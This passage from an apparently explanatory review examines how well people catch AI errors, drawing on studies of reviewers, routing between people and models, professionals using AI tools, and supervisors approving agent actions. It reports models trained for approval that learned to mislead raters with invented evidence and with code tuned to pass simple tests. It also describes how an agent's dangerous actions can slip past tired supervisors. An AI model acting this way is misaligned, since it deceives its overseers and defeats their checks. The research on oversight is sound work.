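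Some of this is reasonable. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. A person who finds no contradiction should become slightly more confident, going from 75% to 80%, and will do so for most of the wrong answers. When they do find one, however, their confidence should drop to 33%. Averaged over all the wrong answers, it should fall from 75% to 66%. A rise in average confidence suggests that people either gave too little weight to the contradictions they found or too much to finding none. (With only 12 wrong answers in the experiment, it's also possible that the web happened to be misleading about several of them.)

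A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. As a group they scored 73%, and the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. This is weak evidence because the group was small and not randomly assigned. Still, scores were between 73% and 75% with GPT-4 alone, online research alone and the two combined, so having both gave people no measurable benefit.

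These results show that Bowman's success doesn't carry over to every task where the model knows more than the reviewer. They don't show how the catch rate changes as the capability gap (the difference in competence between a system and its reviewer on a task) grows. To measure that, researchers would have to test the same reviewers with a series of increasingly capable models. The participants were also mostly laypeople, and the researchers limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tried.

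### Training a model to win approval

The models in the experiments so far weren't trained specifically to get wrong answers past these reviewers, but training can push a model toward doing so by accident. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to score well with the second. If raters approve some wrong answers, the first model can raise its score by producing more answers like them.

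Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then had people judge the models' outputs from before and after training. For the passage questions, which had two options each, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. For the programs, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

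For the passages, the researchers used two training signals, one based on ratings of similar answers and one on the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because they had noticed people tended to check programs with a few simple tests. The table gives the catch rates, calculated from the reported share of wrong outputs that people accepted. It covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

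| Task and training signal | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Passages, ratings of similar answers** | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| **Passages, general chatbot preferences** | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| **Programs, two simplest tests** | 70.4% | 52.1% |

The models barely became more accurate, so in the earlier formula, *m* fell while *a* stayed about the same. On the passages, reviewers of the trained models caught fewer than half of the errors, which is fewer than random guessing would catch.

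The trained models' wrong answers came with more convincing evidence, some of it invented and some quoted selectively from the passage. Their arguments also contradicted themselves less often, which removed one of the clues that had helped reviewers in other experiments. Their programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27% of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58%, but only the trained model's passed every test the reviewer wrote.

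Nobody had told the models to mislead people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the danger is greatest for work that developers can't mark automatically and must rely on raters to judge. Premise 4 is also most plausible for this kind of work.

These effects may differ in size in current systems, because Wen and colleagues used models with 7 billion parameters, small even in 2024, and gave reviewers little time. The experiment is better evidence that training for approval can lower the catch rate than of how much it does so today. Earlier debate experiments, which *Confirmation bias* summarises, found that judges became less accurate as the AI adviser arguing for an assigned answer became stronger.

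### What persuasion experiments show about review

More recent experiments show how persuasive AI has become. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing.

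The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated conversation did, and the AI shifted it by a further 4.6 points. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers followed up five to ten months later, but that does little to help a reviewer who has to make a decision right away.

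The participants in these experiments gave opinions on policies, which can't be marked right or wrong, and the AI was instructed to persuade them. A reviewer's job is to find mistakes, and a radiologist who doubts a tool's reading can go back to the scan. The experiments therefore don't measure how often reviewers catch errors, and a system that changes people's views on immigration won't necessarily get a false diagnosis past a doctor.

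They are more informative about what people notice when they are not looking for errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. If reviewers behave similarly, a system could win approval by giving them more claims than they have time to check.

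Limiting how much a system can write might help. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. It was still persuasive, though, and the experiments did not test whether shorter answers make errors easier to catch.

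### When deferring is the right decision

Someone could object that deferring to the model wasn't a mistake, since the model was right more often than the participants were. In the first experiment on specialist questions, participants would have done better by deferring more.

The objection is correct for single decisions, even when the reviewer notices warning signs. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, a reviewer choosing between two answers should reject the system's answer only when it is probably wrong. For a system that is right with probability a, a warning sign justifies rejection only if it is at least a / (1 − a) times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. That ratio is 3 for a system that is right 75% of the time, 19 at 95%, and 99 at 99%.

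Suppose a radiologist's only warning sign that a tool is wrong is an odd-looking highlight, which appears on 30% of the tool's wrong readings and 3% of its right ones. If the tool is right 75% of the time, a highlighted reading is 77% likely to be wrong, and the radiologist should reject it. If the tool is right 95% of the time, a highlighted reading is only 34% likely to be wrong, and the radiologist should accept it. The radiologist therefore catches 30% of the less accurate tool's errors but none of the more accurate tool's, despite being equally perceptive and making the best decision each time.

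This is a second way a better system can lower the catch rate. Training reviewers to resist automation bias wouldn't prevent it, because no bias is involved, but letting them do more than accept or overrule the tool might. For example, a reviewer who sees a 34% chance that the tool is wrong has too little reason to overrule it but a very good reason to ask a colleague to look at the scan.

A reviewer who always defers still provides no check on the system, as in Fok and Weld's example of the AI that is almost never wrong. Such a reviewer lets every error through and provides no information about *a*, although the case for deferring depends on it. Suppose an update lowers a tool's accuracy from 95% to 80%. A reviewer who accepts everything will approve all of the tool's outputs both before and after the update. One who catches 40% of errors and never rejects a right answer will go from 20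 rejections per 1,000 outputs to 80, and somebody looking at the log will see that something has changed. Even if the reviewer catches only 5% of errors, rejections will rise from two or three to ten. Reviewers who catch few errors can therefore still provide some warning of a general decline, as long as they keep judging for themselves. They are much less likely to reveal a rare failure that happens only in particular circumstances.

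The people making decisions can defer to the system while somebody else measures its accuracy on questions with known answers. This works if the test questions resemble the ones that matter, but for a system more capable than any expert, the hardest questions may have no known answers. Good results on easier questions don't establish that the system is right about the harder ones. *Confirmation bias* gives the example of a reviewer who has to judge whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' goals. The reviewer has seen the model answer hard questions correctly in many fields and may be inclined to believe this claim too. But the model's record in law or medicine shows what it knows, and a model with different goals could have built the same record.

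## Whether people and AI still make different mistakes

A reviewer can improve on an AI's answers only by being right about some questions that the AI gets wrong. Someone who knows less than the AI can still do this if they make mistakes on different questions. Researchers can test for this by giving people and models the same questions and comparing which ones each gets right.

### Opportunity, risk and the perfect router

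*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Most of the tasks resemble oversight, such as judging whether a chatbot's message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. In the study, 416 online workers gave 35,613 judgements. The most common answer among three workers counted as a committee's answer. The table compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with committees that worked without help.

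| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Committee right** | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| **Committee wrong** | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and the committees on 62.5%. The opportunity, which is the share of questions on which people are right and the AI is wrong, was 12.7%. Switching to the human answer on those questions would correct an error. The risk, which is the share on which people are wrong and the AI is right, was 15.5%, and switching on those questions would introduce an error.

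A router decides, question by question, whose answer counts. A perfect router would choose the right answer whenever either side had it:

perfect router's accuracy = AI accuracy + opportunity = 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

It beats the AI by the opportunity and the people by the risk, so its gain over whichever does better alone is the smaller of those two amounts, here 12.7 points.

If people's mistakes had been independent of Sonnet's, the opportunity would have been 62.5% × 34.7%, or about 22%. People and Sonnet therefore share many more mistakes than chance would produce, but Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash share even more. On the questions held out for testing, a perfect router between the two models would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for one between people and either model.

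Some of this opportunity may come from luck. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip would be right on about half of the questions the AI gets wrong. Pairing a coin with an AI that is right 65.3% of the time gives an opportunity of 17.4% and a perfect router's score of 82.7%, both higher than the committees'. No real router could benefit from this, because a coin flip carries no information about the answer. Luck is a serious concern for the deception dataset, where people and Sonnet were each right less than half the time on a yes-or-no question.

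People's disagreements with Sonnet were better evidence of its errors than a coin's would be. Sonnet was wrong about 35% of the time overall, and that rate would be the same when a coin flip disagreed with it. When a committee disagreed, Sonnet was wrong at least 45% of the time (12.7 / 28.2). Disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but the committee's answer in those cases was still more likely to be wrong than right.

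### What help does to the opportunity

Shi and colleagues also tested two kinds of help. In the first, people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. The candidates appeared in random order and without confidence figures, to discourage people from simply taking the model's top answer. In the second, Gemini divided the question into smaller tasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the reported figures.

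| | Sonnet, people alone | Sonnet, candidate answers | Gemini, people alone | Gemini, divided tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Committee accuracy** | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| **Committee right when the AI was wrong** | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| **Opportunity** | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| **Risk** | 15.5% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 6.9% |
| **Perfect router's accuracy** | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

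Help changed committee accuracy by at most two points. Committees with help corrected far fewer of the AI's errors, but they made up for this by doing better where the AI was right, by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points with divided tasks. With divided tasks, people became more accurate than Gemini alone, but a perfect router would have gained less from them.

The loss extended to questions about danger. Unaided committees gave the right answer on detailed but unsafe plans for a household robot 89.7% of the time. Accuracy on these plans fell to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with divided tasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

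Offering people alternatives didn't prevent this. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception dataset. In one example, a chatbot had given a user an answer that assumed he was male, then told him it had no information about his gender. All three unaided raters called this deceptive. Sonnet's panel offered both that reading and the opposite one, but two of the three people who saw the panel chose the reading that the chatbot was being truthful.

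Dividing the task often left people with little to do. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller tasks, so people mostly reviewed its work.

Several features of the experiment make the causes uncertain. Shi and colleagues collected each condition as a separate study, and it isn't clear from their records that they assigned people at random, so they report differences between conditions, not effects of the help. They tested candidate answers only with Sonnet and task division only with Gemini, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the model. The models giving help also couldn't search the web, while the versions answering alone could on two of the datasets, which probably explains much of a 26-point fall in accuracy on factual questions with candidate answers.

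Some of the answer keys were also doubtful. In one case where people seemed to have relied too much on the model's suspicion, the transcript did contain the data leak the model had described. Errors like this in the key make good judgement look like overreliance, but they would have to be common to explain falls of 14 and 16 points, and the researchers had looked for datasets with at least 90% of labels correct.

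### Why an earlier study found less harm

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reported a milder result from similar help. People saw the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 122 questions the model was unsure about. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on the questions the model had got right and by 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%, on those it had got wrong. The 5.3-point rise could easily be chance.

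When the model was wrong, its help didn't significantly change how often people were right in this study, but seemed to make them right much less often in the later study by Shi and colleagues. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% interval around the 5.3-point rise in this study runs from a fall of about two points to a rise of about 13, whereas individuals in the later study lost 12.6 points with candidate answers, averaged over the datasets.

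One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues tested help only where the model was unsure. Unaided people were right on 19.3% of its errors there, so they had few corrections to lose. Shi and colleagues tested all of their questions, including those the model got wrong with full confidence. On those questions, its candidates are more likely to include a good argument for a wrong answer and no good argument for the right one. The assistant in the earlier study could also search the web, so it sometimes gave the right answer to a question the model had got wrong on its own. The models, questions and raters also differed, and no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

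In the earlier data, majority voting helped much less when people had seen the candidate answers. On the 122 questions, it raised the accuracy of unaided people from 28.4% to 35.2%, but raised the accuracy of people who had seen the answers only from 38.3% to 38.5%. Voting helps when people make different mistakes, and people who read the same suggestions probably made more of the same ones. An organisation that assigns three reviewers to each case and shows them all the same AI advice may get little more accuracy than it would from one reviewer.

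### Why routing recovers so little

Even if people can still make all the corrections they would make without AI, somebody has to know which questions to give them. Xu and colleagues set rules for this using some of their 1,586 questions and tested the rules on the other 952. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the majority of unaided people was right on 49.9%. On 8.9% of the questions, the majority was right and the model was wrong, but the best rule gained only 0.4 points over the model, a net four extra right answers. The study was far too small to distinguish that from no gain.

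Shi and colleagues had more opportunity to work with and did little better. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and type of help. Even when they picked the routing rule that did best on the test questions for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Across all the test questions, routing between Sonnet and unaided people gained about 0.9 points over Sonnet, of about 12 that a perfect router would have gained. (Jain led both projects and was first author of the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, so the three are not independent checks on one another.)

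A router gains from each opportunity case it sends to people and loses from each risk case:

router's accuracy = AI accuracy + opportunity cases sent to people − risk cases sent to people

Risk and opportunity are both shares of all questions. A router produces a net gain only if it is at least R times as likely to send an opportunity case as a risk case, where R is the ratio of risk to opportunity. R was 1.2 for Sonnet and unaided people, and about 3 in the earlier study, where the reported accuracies imply a risk of about 28%.

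Most routers keep the AI's answer when its confidence is high and use the person's answer when it is low. This worked in Jain and colleagues' study because people did better than the model on the sentences where its confidence was low. But the questions on which a model has low confidence may be hard for people too. That was mostly the case in Xu and colleagues' study, where individuals answered 43.5% of all test questions correctly but only 28.4% of those on which the model was least confident.

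A rule that refers cases to people only when the AI's confidence is low never refers the errors that the AI makes confidently. Shi and colleagues had Sonnet answer each question five times and treated agreement among its answers as confidence. In 39 cases involving unsafe plans for the household robot, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times and people had the right one. The router kept Sonnet's answer in all 39.

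As with confidence displays, better calibration helps only if the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating confidence for GPT-5-mini on tasks about deception, and none separated them noticeably better than guessing. Confidence was more informative for Sonnet across the later study's questions, with an AUC of 0.73, but many errors still looked safe.

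Routing by subject matter might avoid the problem, since it doesn't depend on the model detecting its own errors. Xu and colleagues had noticed that people caught social manipulation, such as a chatbot coaxing a user into finding a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues wrote rules based on these observations and had GPT-5.4-mini apply them to the new questions. Accuracy was 1.1 points below that of the model alone, a difference well within chance, and 15 points below that of a perfect router. The differences between people and one model on one set of tasks apparently didn't carry over to another.

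Routing worked worst on the tasks most relevant to oversight, and changing the method often left the same errors in place. On the three datasets about safety and deception, a confidence rule and two versions of the written rules all missed the same 59% of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, the corrections that all three missed made up only 3% or 4%.

### Whether reviewers should see the AI's prediction

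In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out the best policy from how people respond to an AI's stated probability. They asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. The researchers calibrated GPT-4o's estimates of the probability that each statement was true and showed them to participants, who could also search the web. They then estimated V(x), the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a probability of x.

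An AI that decides alone is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so the best policy lets the AI decide wherever that probability exceeds V(x). At x = 0.5, the AI would be right half the time and people were right 62% of the time, so people should decide. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than if they had followed the AI. The estimated best policy automates those cases and gives people the ones in between, with the AI's prediction shown.

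| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| **AI alone** | 73.3% |
| **People alone** | 67.3% |
| **People, with the AI's prediction** | 73.5% |
| **AI when confident, otherwise people alone** | 74.8% |
| **AI when confident, otherwise people with its prediction** | 75.1% |

Whether to show people the AI's prediction depends on who decides the cases where the AI is confident. If people must decide every case, seeing the prediction raises their accuracy by about six points. If the AI decides the confident cases, seeing its prediction on the rest adds only 0.3 points, because a figure near 50% gives people very little information. In a second experiment that tested the policies, each one's accuracy came within 1.6 points of the forecast, and the last two policies were statistically indistinguishable.

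People in this experiment gave the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own information. When participants reported that a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. Giving the AI too little weight is compatible with the evidence of overreliance, because people can lose accuracy by underweighting confident predictions and still fail to correct the AI when they follow a wrong one. Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave even odds, which leaves less chance of finding a confident error.

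The best policy has a weakness as a plan for oversight because it assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If the AI gives a statement a 70% chance of being true, the policy classifies it as true without human review, even though three in ten such statements are false. That is the right choice under this assumption. But if passing a false statement were much worse than rejecting a true one, people might need to review many more cases, provided they could find the false ones. The 0.3-point benefit of showing the AI's prediction would then be a weak reason to show it to reviewers whose job is to disagree when necessary.

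### What better models leave for people to correct

People's opportunity to correct models must shrink as the models approach perfect accuracy, but oversight depends more on whether people can still correct the same share of the remaining errors. Shi and colleagues' data can be used for a rough test of this, because their study compared the same unaided committees with three models, including the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B. Each cell of the table gives the model's accuracy, followed by the share of its errors on which the committee was right, calculated from the published accuracies.

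| Task | Qwen | Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts that people can search for** | 8% / 80% | 81% / 53% | 89% / 38% |
| **Plans for a household robot** | 77% / 60% | 78% / 46% | 84% / 41% |
| **Sabotage by an AI agent** | 64% / 55% | 69% / 51% | 72% / 43% |
| **Cultural knowledge** | 62% / 52% | 73% / 40% | 67% / 50% |
| **Deceptive messages** | 37% / 27% | 47% / 28% | 43% / 27% |

On the first four tasks, the more accurate the model, the smaller the share of its errors that people got right. This would fit with better models first ceasing to make the mistakes that people recognise. But the evidence is thin. Deceptive messages and the other three datasets show no clear trend, and Gemini made only 26 errors on the searchable facts, ten of which people got right. Web search also accounts for much of the gap between Qwen and the other two models on that task.

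Developers might be able to reduce people's opportunity to correct a model without making it more knowledgeable. Most of the cultural questions have exactly one true option, but Sonnet often marked several as true, and people corrected this 96 times. A different instruction might fix many of those errors. People also correctly refused 48 unsafe robot tasks that Sonnet accepted, but they refused 15 safe ones that it correctly accepted. This looks partly like people having a lower threshold for refusing, which a developer could give the model directly.

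The size of the opportunity in these studies also depends on which tasks the researchers chose. Shi and colleagues looked for tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. For example, they rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in programs because the model scored 95.8%. Their 12.7% figure therefore applies to tasks that were still difficult for models, not to AI work in general.

Routing gets harder as the model improves, even if people lose none of their skill. With Sonnet, committees were right on 36.7% of the AI's errors and 76.3% of the questions it got right. If those rates held for an AI that is right 95% of the time, the committee would be right and the AI wrong on 1.8% of questions (the opportunity), and the reverse would be true on 22.5% (the risk). To match the accuracy of the AI alone, a router would have to be more than 12 times as likely to send people a given opportunity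 case as a given risk case.

Agarwal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by replacing GPT-4o in their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy still gives people a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but it is only negligibly more accurate than the newer model alone. They didn't rerun the experiment, so the estimate assumes that people shown a probability of 50% do equally well whichever model produced it. That assumption could fail if the statements a stronger model rates near 50% are also harder for people.

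None of this establishes what happens when a system outperforms people at everything, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Their raters were laypeople who were about as accurate as the models, and specialists might still correct errors that these raters missed. People may not keep an advantage even on questions about human preferences. When the raters had to say which of two replies another person had preferred, they were right 46% of the time on the test questions and Sonnet 53%, although neither saw the earlier conversation. Measuring opportunity also requires knowing the correct answers. When a person disagrees with a system that knows more than any expert, there may be no way to tell whether the disagreement is an opportunity or a risk.

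## Professional reviewers and people supervising agents

The raters in those studies were laypeople, like most participants in the earlier experiments, so premise 3, that the laboratory results hold for real reviewers, remains open. Several researchers have tested people with professional training. Others have studied people who supervise AI agents and must approve actions as well as answers.

### Teachers and a wrong grade

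*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10. Some were told that the grade came from a colleague, and others that it came from an AI system. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade without finding any mistakes themselves. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

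The table shows how far, on average, those grades were from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points away.

| | Grade attributed to a colleague | Grade attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Too harsh (fair grade 8)** | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| **Too lenient (fair grade 2)** | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). They describe this as a 22% wider gap, although the unadjusted averages differ by about 14%. The label made no significant difference for the lenient grade.

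For oversight, the size of the remaining error matters more than its labelled source. Even with the correct and incorrect answers listed in front of them, teachers left roughly half of the harsh error in place, whoever they thought had made it. Some of this may have been deliberate, since several teachers commented that they consider a student's illness or learning difficulties when they grade. A teacher might reasonably give a struggling student more than 2 on those grounds, but they are a less convincing reason to give less than 8 to a student who got four out of five answers right.

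In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), Megalokonomou explains the label's effect by saying that people read an AI's strictness "as competence". The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. In a statistical analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the effect on harsh grades, but teachers gave these ratings after choosing their own grade. The paper also reports that teachers rated AI graders as less able than colleagues in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the AI label raising their opinion of the grader.

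The label had a clear effect on teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those who considered themselves good with technology, but no clear effect on older teachers, those without postgraduate degrees or those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between these groups are uncertain. Still, the results provide no evidence that being comfortable with technology protects a reviewer. Years of teaching made no significant difference.

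No group graded the exercise without a suggested grade, so the experiment can't show whether AI advice made teachers grade worse than they would have alone. Each teacher also made only one judgement, and the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

### Doctors, nurses and radiologists

Schlicker and colleagues used their heart-sound experiment to test whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse. They told the 48 participants that the AI had been 96% accurate when its developers tested it. Participants then classified four blocks of ten recordings, on which the AI was right 90%, 60%, 50% and then 0% of the time. In the last block, the picture of each heart sound came from a different recording than the audio, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

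Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the group that had to judge each recording before seeing the AI's advice, the accuracy of these first judgements did not significantly decline. These participants would have done better in the later blocks if they had kept their first answers, but they became less confident in them as the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have questioned themselves rather than the AI, perhaps because they had heard that it was 96% accurate.

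Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. Yet they rejected 58% of the AI's recommendations in the last block, compared with between 9% and 29% in the first, a range inferred from their accuracy. A hospital that counted rejections could have detected the decline even though most of its doctors had not. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy doctors to spot malfunctions, because they can monitor a system across many patients.

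The participants were less experienced than the word "physicians" implies, since 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. The results were the same after the researchers allowed for experience, but they could easily have missed a difference with so few experienced doctors. The participants also couldn't examine the patient, and few real tools would deteriorate as quickly or completely as the one in the study.

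Nurses did even worse when an AI misled them. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency attention, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both.

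Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The AI did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own, so the nurses should have been able to correct it. But when shown a misleading prediction, they consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

Unlike the teacher and heart-sound studies, this one tested an explanation. Adding the highlighted data to the prediction made no significant difference, as we would expect from premise 1. The highlighted data alone had an effect similar to the prediction's, but weaker. However, 97% of the participants were students. Also, the percentages for the effects describe changes in a score based on concern ratings, so they can't be converted into catch rates.

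The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest evidence about experience, a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for reporting them. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

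| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would barely notice this difference. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, these figures imply that the most experienced group would be right about 80% of the time and the least experienced about 77%.

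Even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating to more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. As with the LSAT questions, they may have caught somewhat more of the wrong suggestions than this implies. The study also compared these mammograms with ones that came with a right suggestion, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated them without help.

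### When errors are rare

All of these reviewers saw far more errors than they would with a tool good enough to use. Every teacher saw a wrong grade, and the AI was wrong on half of the heart sounds and about a quarter of the mammograms. Sensible reviewers are more suspicious when errors are common, so these experiments probably overstate the share of errors the same people would catch at work.

A hypothetical reviewer shows how large the difference could be. This reviewer has a sensitivity (d′) of 2, higher than any group in the earlier tables, and considers a missed error ten times as bad as a false rejection. Under the earlier rule, this weighting cuts the ratio needed for a warning sign to justify rejection to a tenth, from 99 to 9.9 for a system that is right 99% of the time. With the same bell curves as before, the best threshold produces these results.

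| Outputs that are wrong | Catch rate | False-rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 98% | 56% |
| **10%** | 85% | 17% |
| **1%** | 44% | 1.6% |
| **0.1%** | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row and never gets tired. Yet a reviewer who catches 98% of errors in the laboratory, where half of the outputs are wrong, could catch only 44% at work, where errors are rarer. Real reviewers don't calculate their thresholds, but rarity seems to affect them in the same way. In baggage screening and similar search tasks, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

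More serious errors justify more suspicion. If a missed error were 1,000 times as bad as a false rejection, the same reviewer should catch 98% of errors even when only 1% of outputs are wrong. But the reviewer would then also reject more than half of the correct outputs, which few workplaces would tolerate for long.

Fatigue is a separate problem because it can make reviewers worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones at any threshold. A radiologist who skims the fiftieth scan of the shift may not see a suspicious patch at all. An employer who plants errors in the queue or reminds reviewers to be strict mainly changes their threshold, while shorter shifts and smaller queues give them a chance to see more of the evidence. In their commentary on medical AI, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argue that relying on people's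 watchfulness is unsafe and suggest ways for designers to support it.

### Approving actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. Its supervisor may have to approve individual actions before they happen, watch the agent and interrupt it, or inspect the finished work.

Approving an action can be easier than checking an answer. A programmer doesn't need to know how to fix a bug to see that an agent shouldn't delete the company's customer database. Other actions are dangerous only in combination. An agent might ask to read a settings file that contains a password, which is then copied into its activity log, and an hour later ask to post the log to a public website. A supervisor who didn't remember that the log contained the password could reasonably approve both actions.

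Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that today's agents wear down the people who supervise them. Users typically have to judge the safety of each step while finishing a task of their own. The agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. It also asks for permission so often that users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue".

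Suppose an agent asks for 200 approvals a day, and one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Checking each request for a minute would take three hours and 20 minutes, while glancing at each for five seconds would take about 17 minutes. Someone who only glances saves about three hours a day. A dangerous request comes along only about once every five days, so on most days they have no reason to think they are doing anything wrong.

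Mitchell and colleagues also worry about what happens over months and years. People who delegate work get less practice at it, and they need that practice to notice the agent's mistakes. New workers may never acquire the skill. Poor oversight could then affect the systems, if developers train them on approvals from people who no longer check the agent's work.

One position paper on supervising agents recommends that developers build in pauses at important moments and help supervisors keep track of what an agent is doing. It also recommends that employers rotate supervisors, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills. The paper draws on earlier research about automation and on users' own accounts, so it doesn't show how much an agent reduces the share of errors its supervisor catches, or how quickly that share falls.

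### Programmers and silent mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about both. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, including students and working professionals. Several described approving an agent's commands without examining them, or checking only whether the final result worked. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some skipped checks deliberately because little was at stake. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One was "snapped" out of it when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

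The researchers then watched 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Most participants rated themselves as intermediate programmers, so they had relevant skills but were not necessarily professionals. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained a mistake that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect that passed all the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

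They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| What participants did | Silent defects, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| **Did more than run the required checks** | 65 |
| **Tested for problems specific to the task** | 40 |
| **Produced evidence that exposed the defect** | 35 |
| **Recognised the defect** | 30 |
| **Fixed it** | 26 |

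(Participants fixed the other two defects by different routes, such as reading and editing the code directly.)

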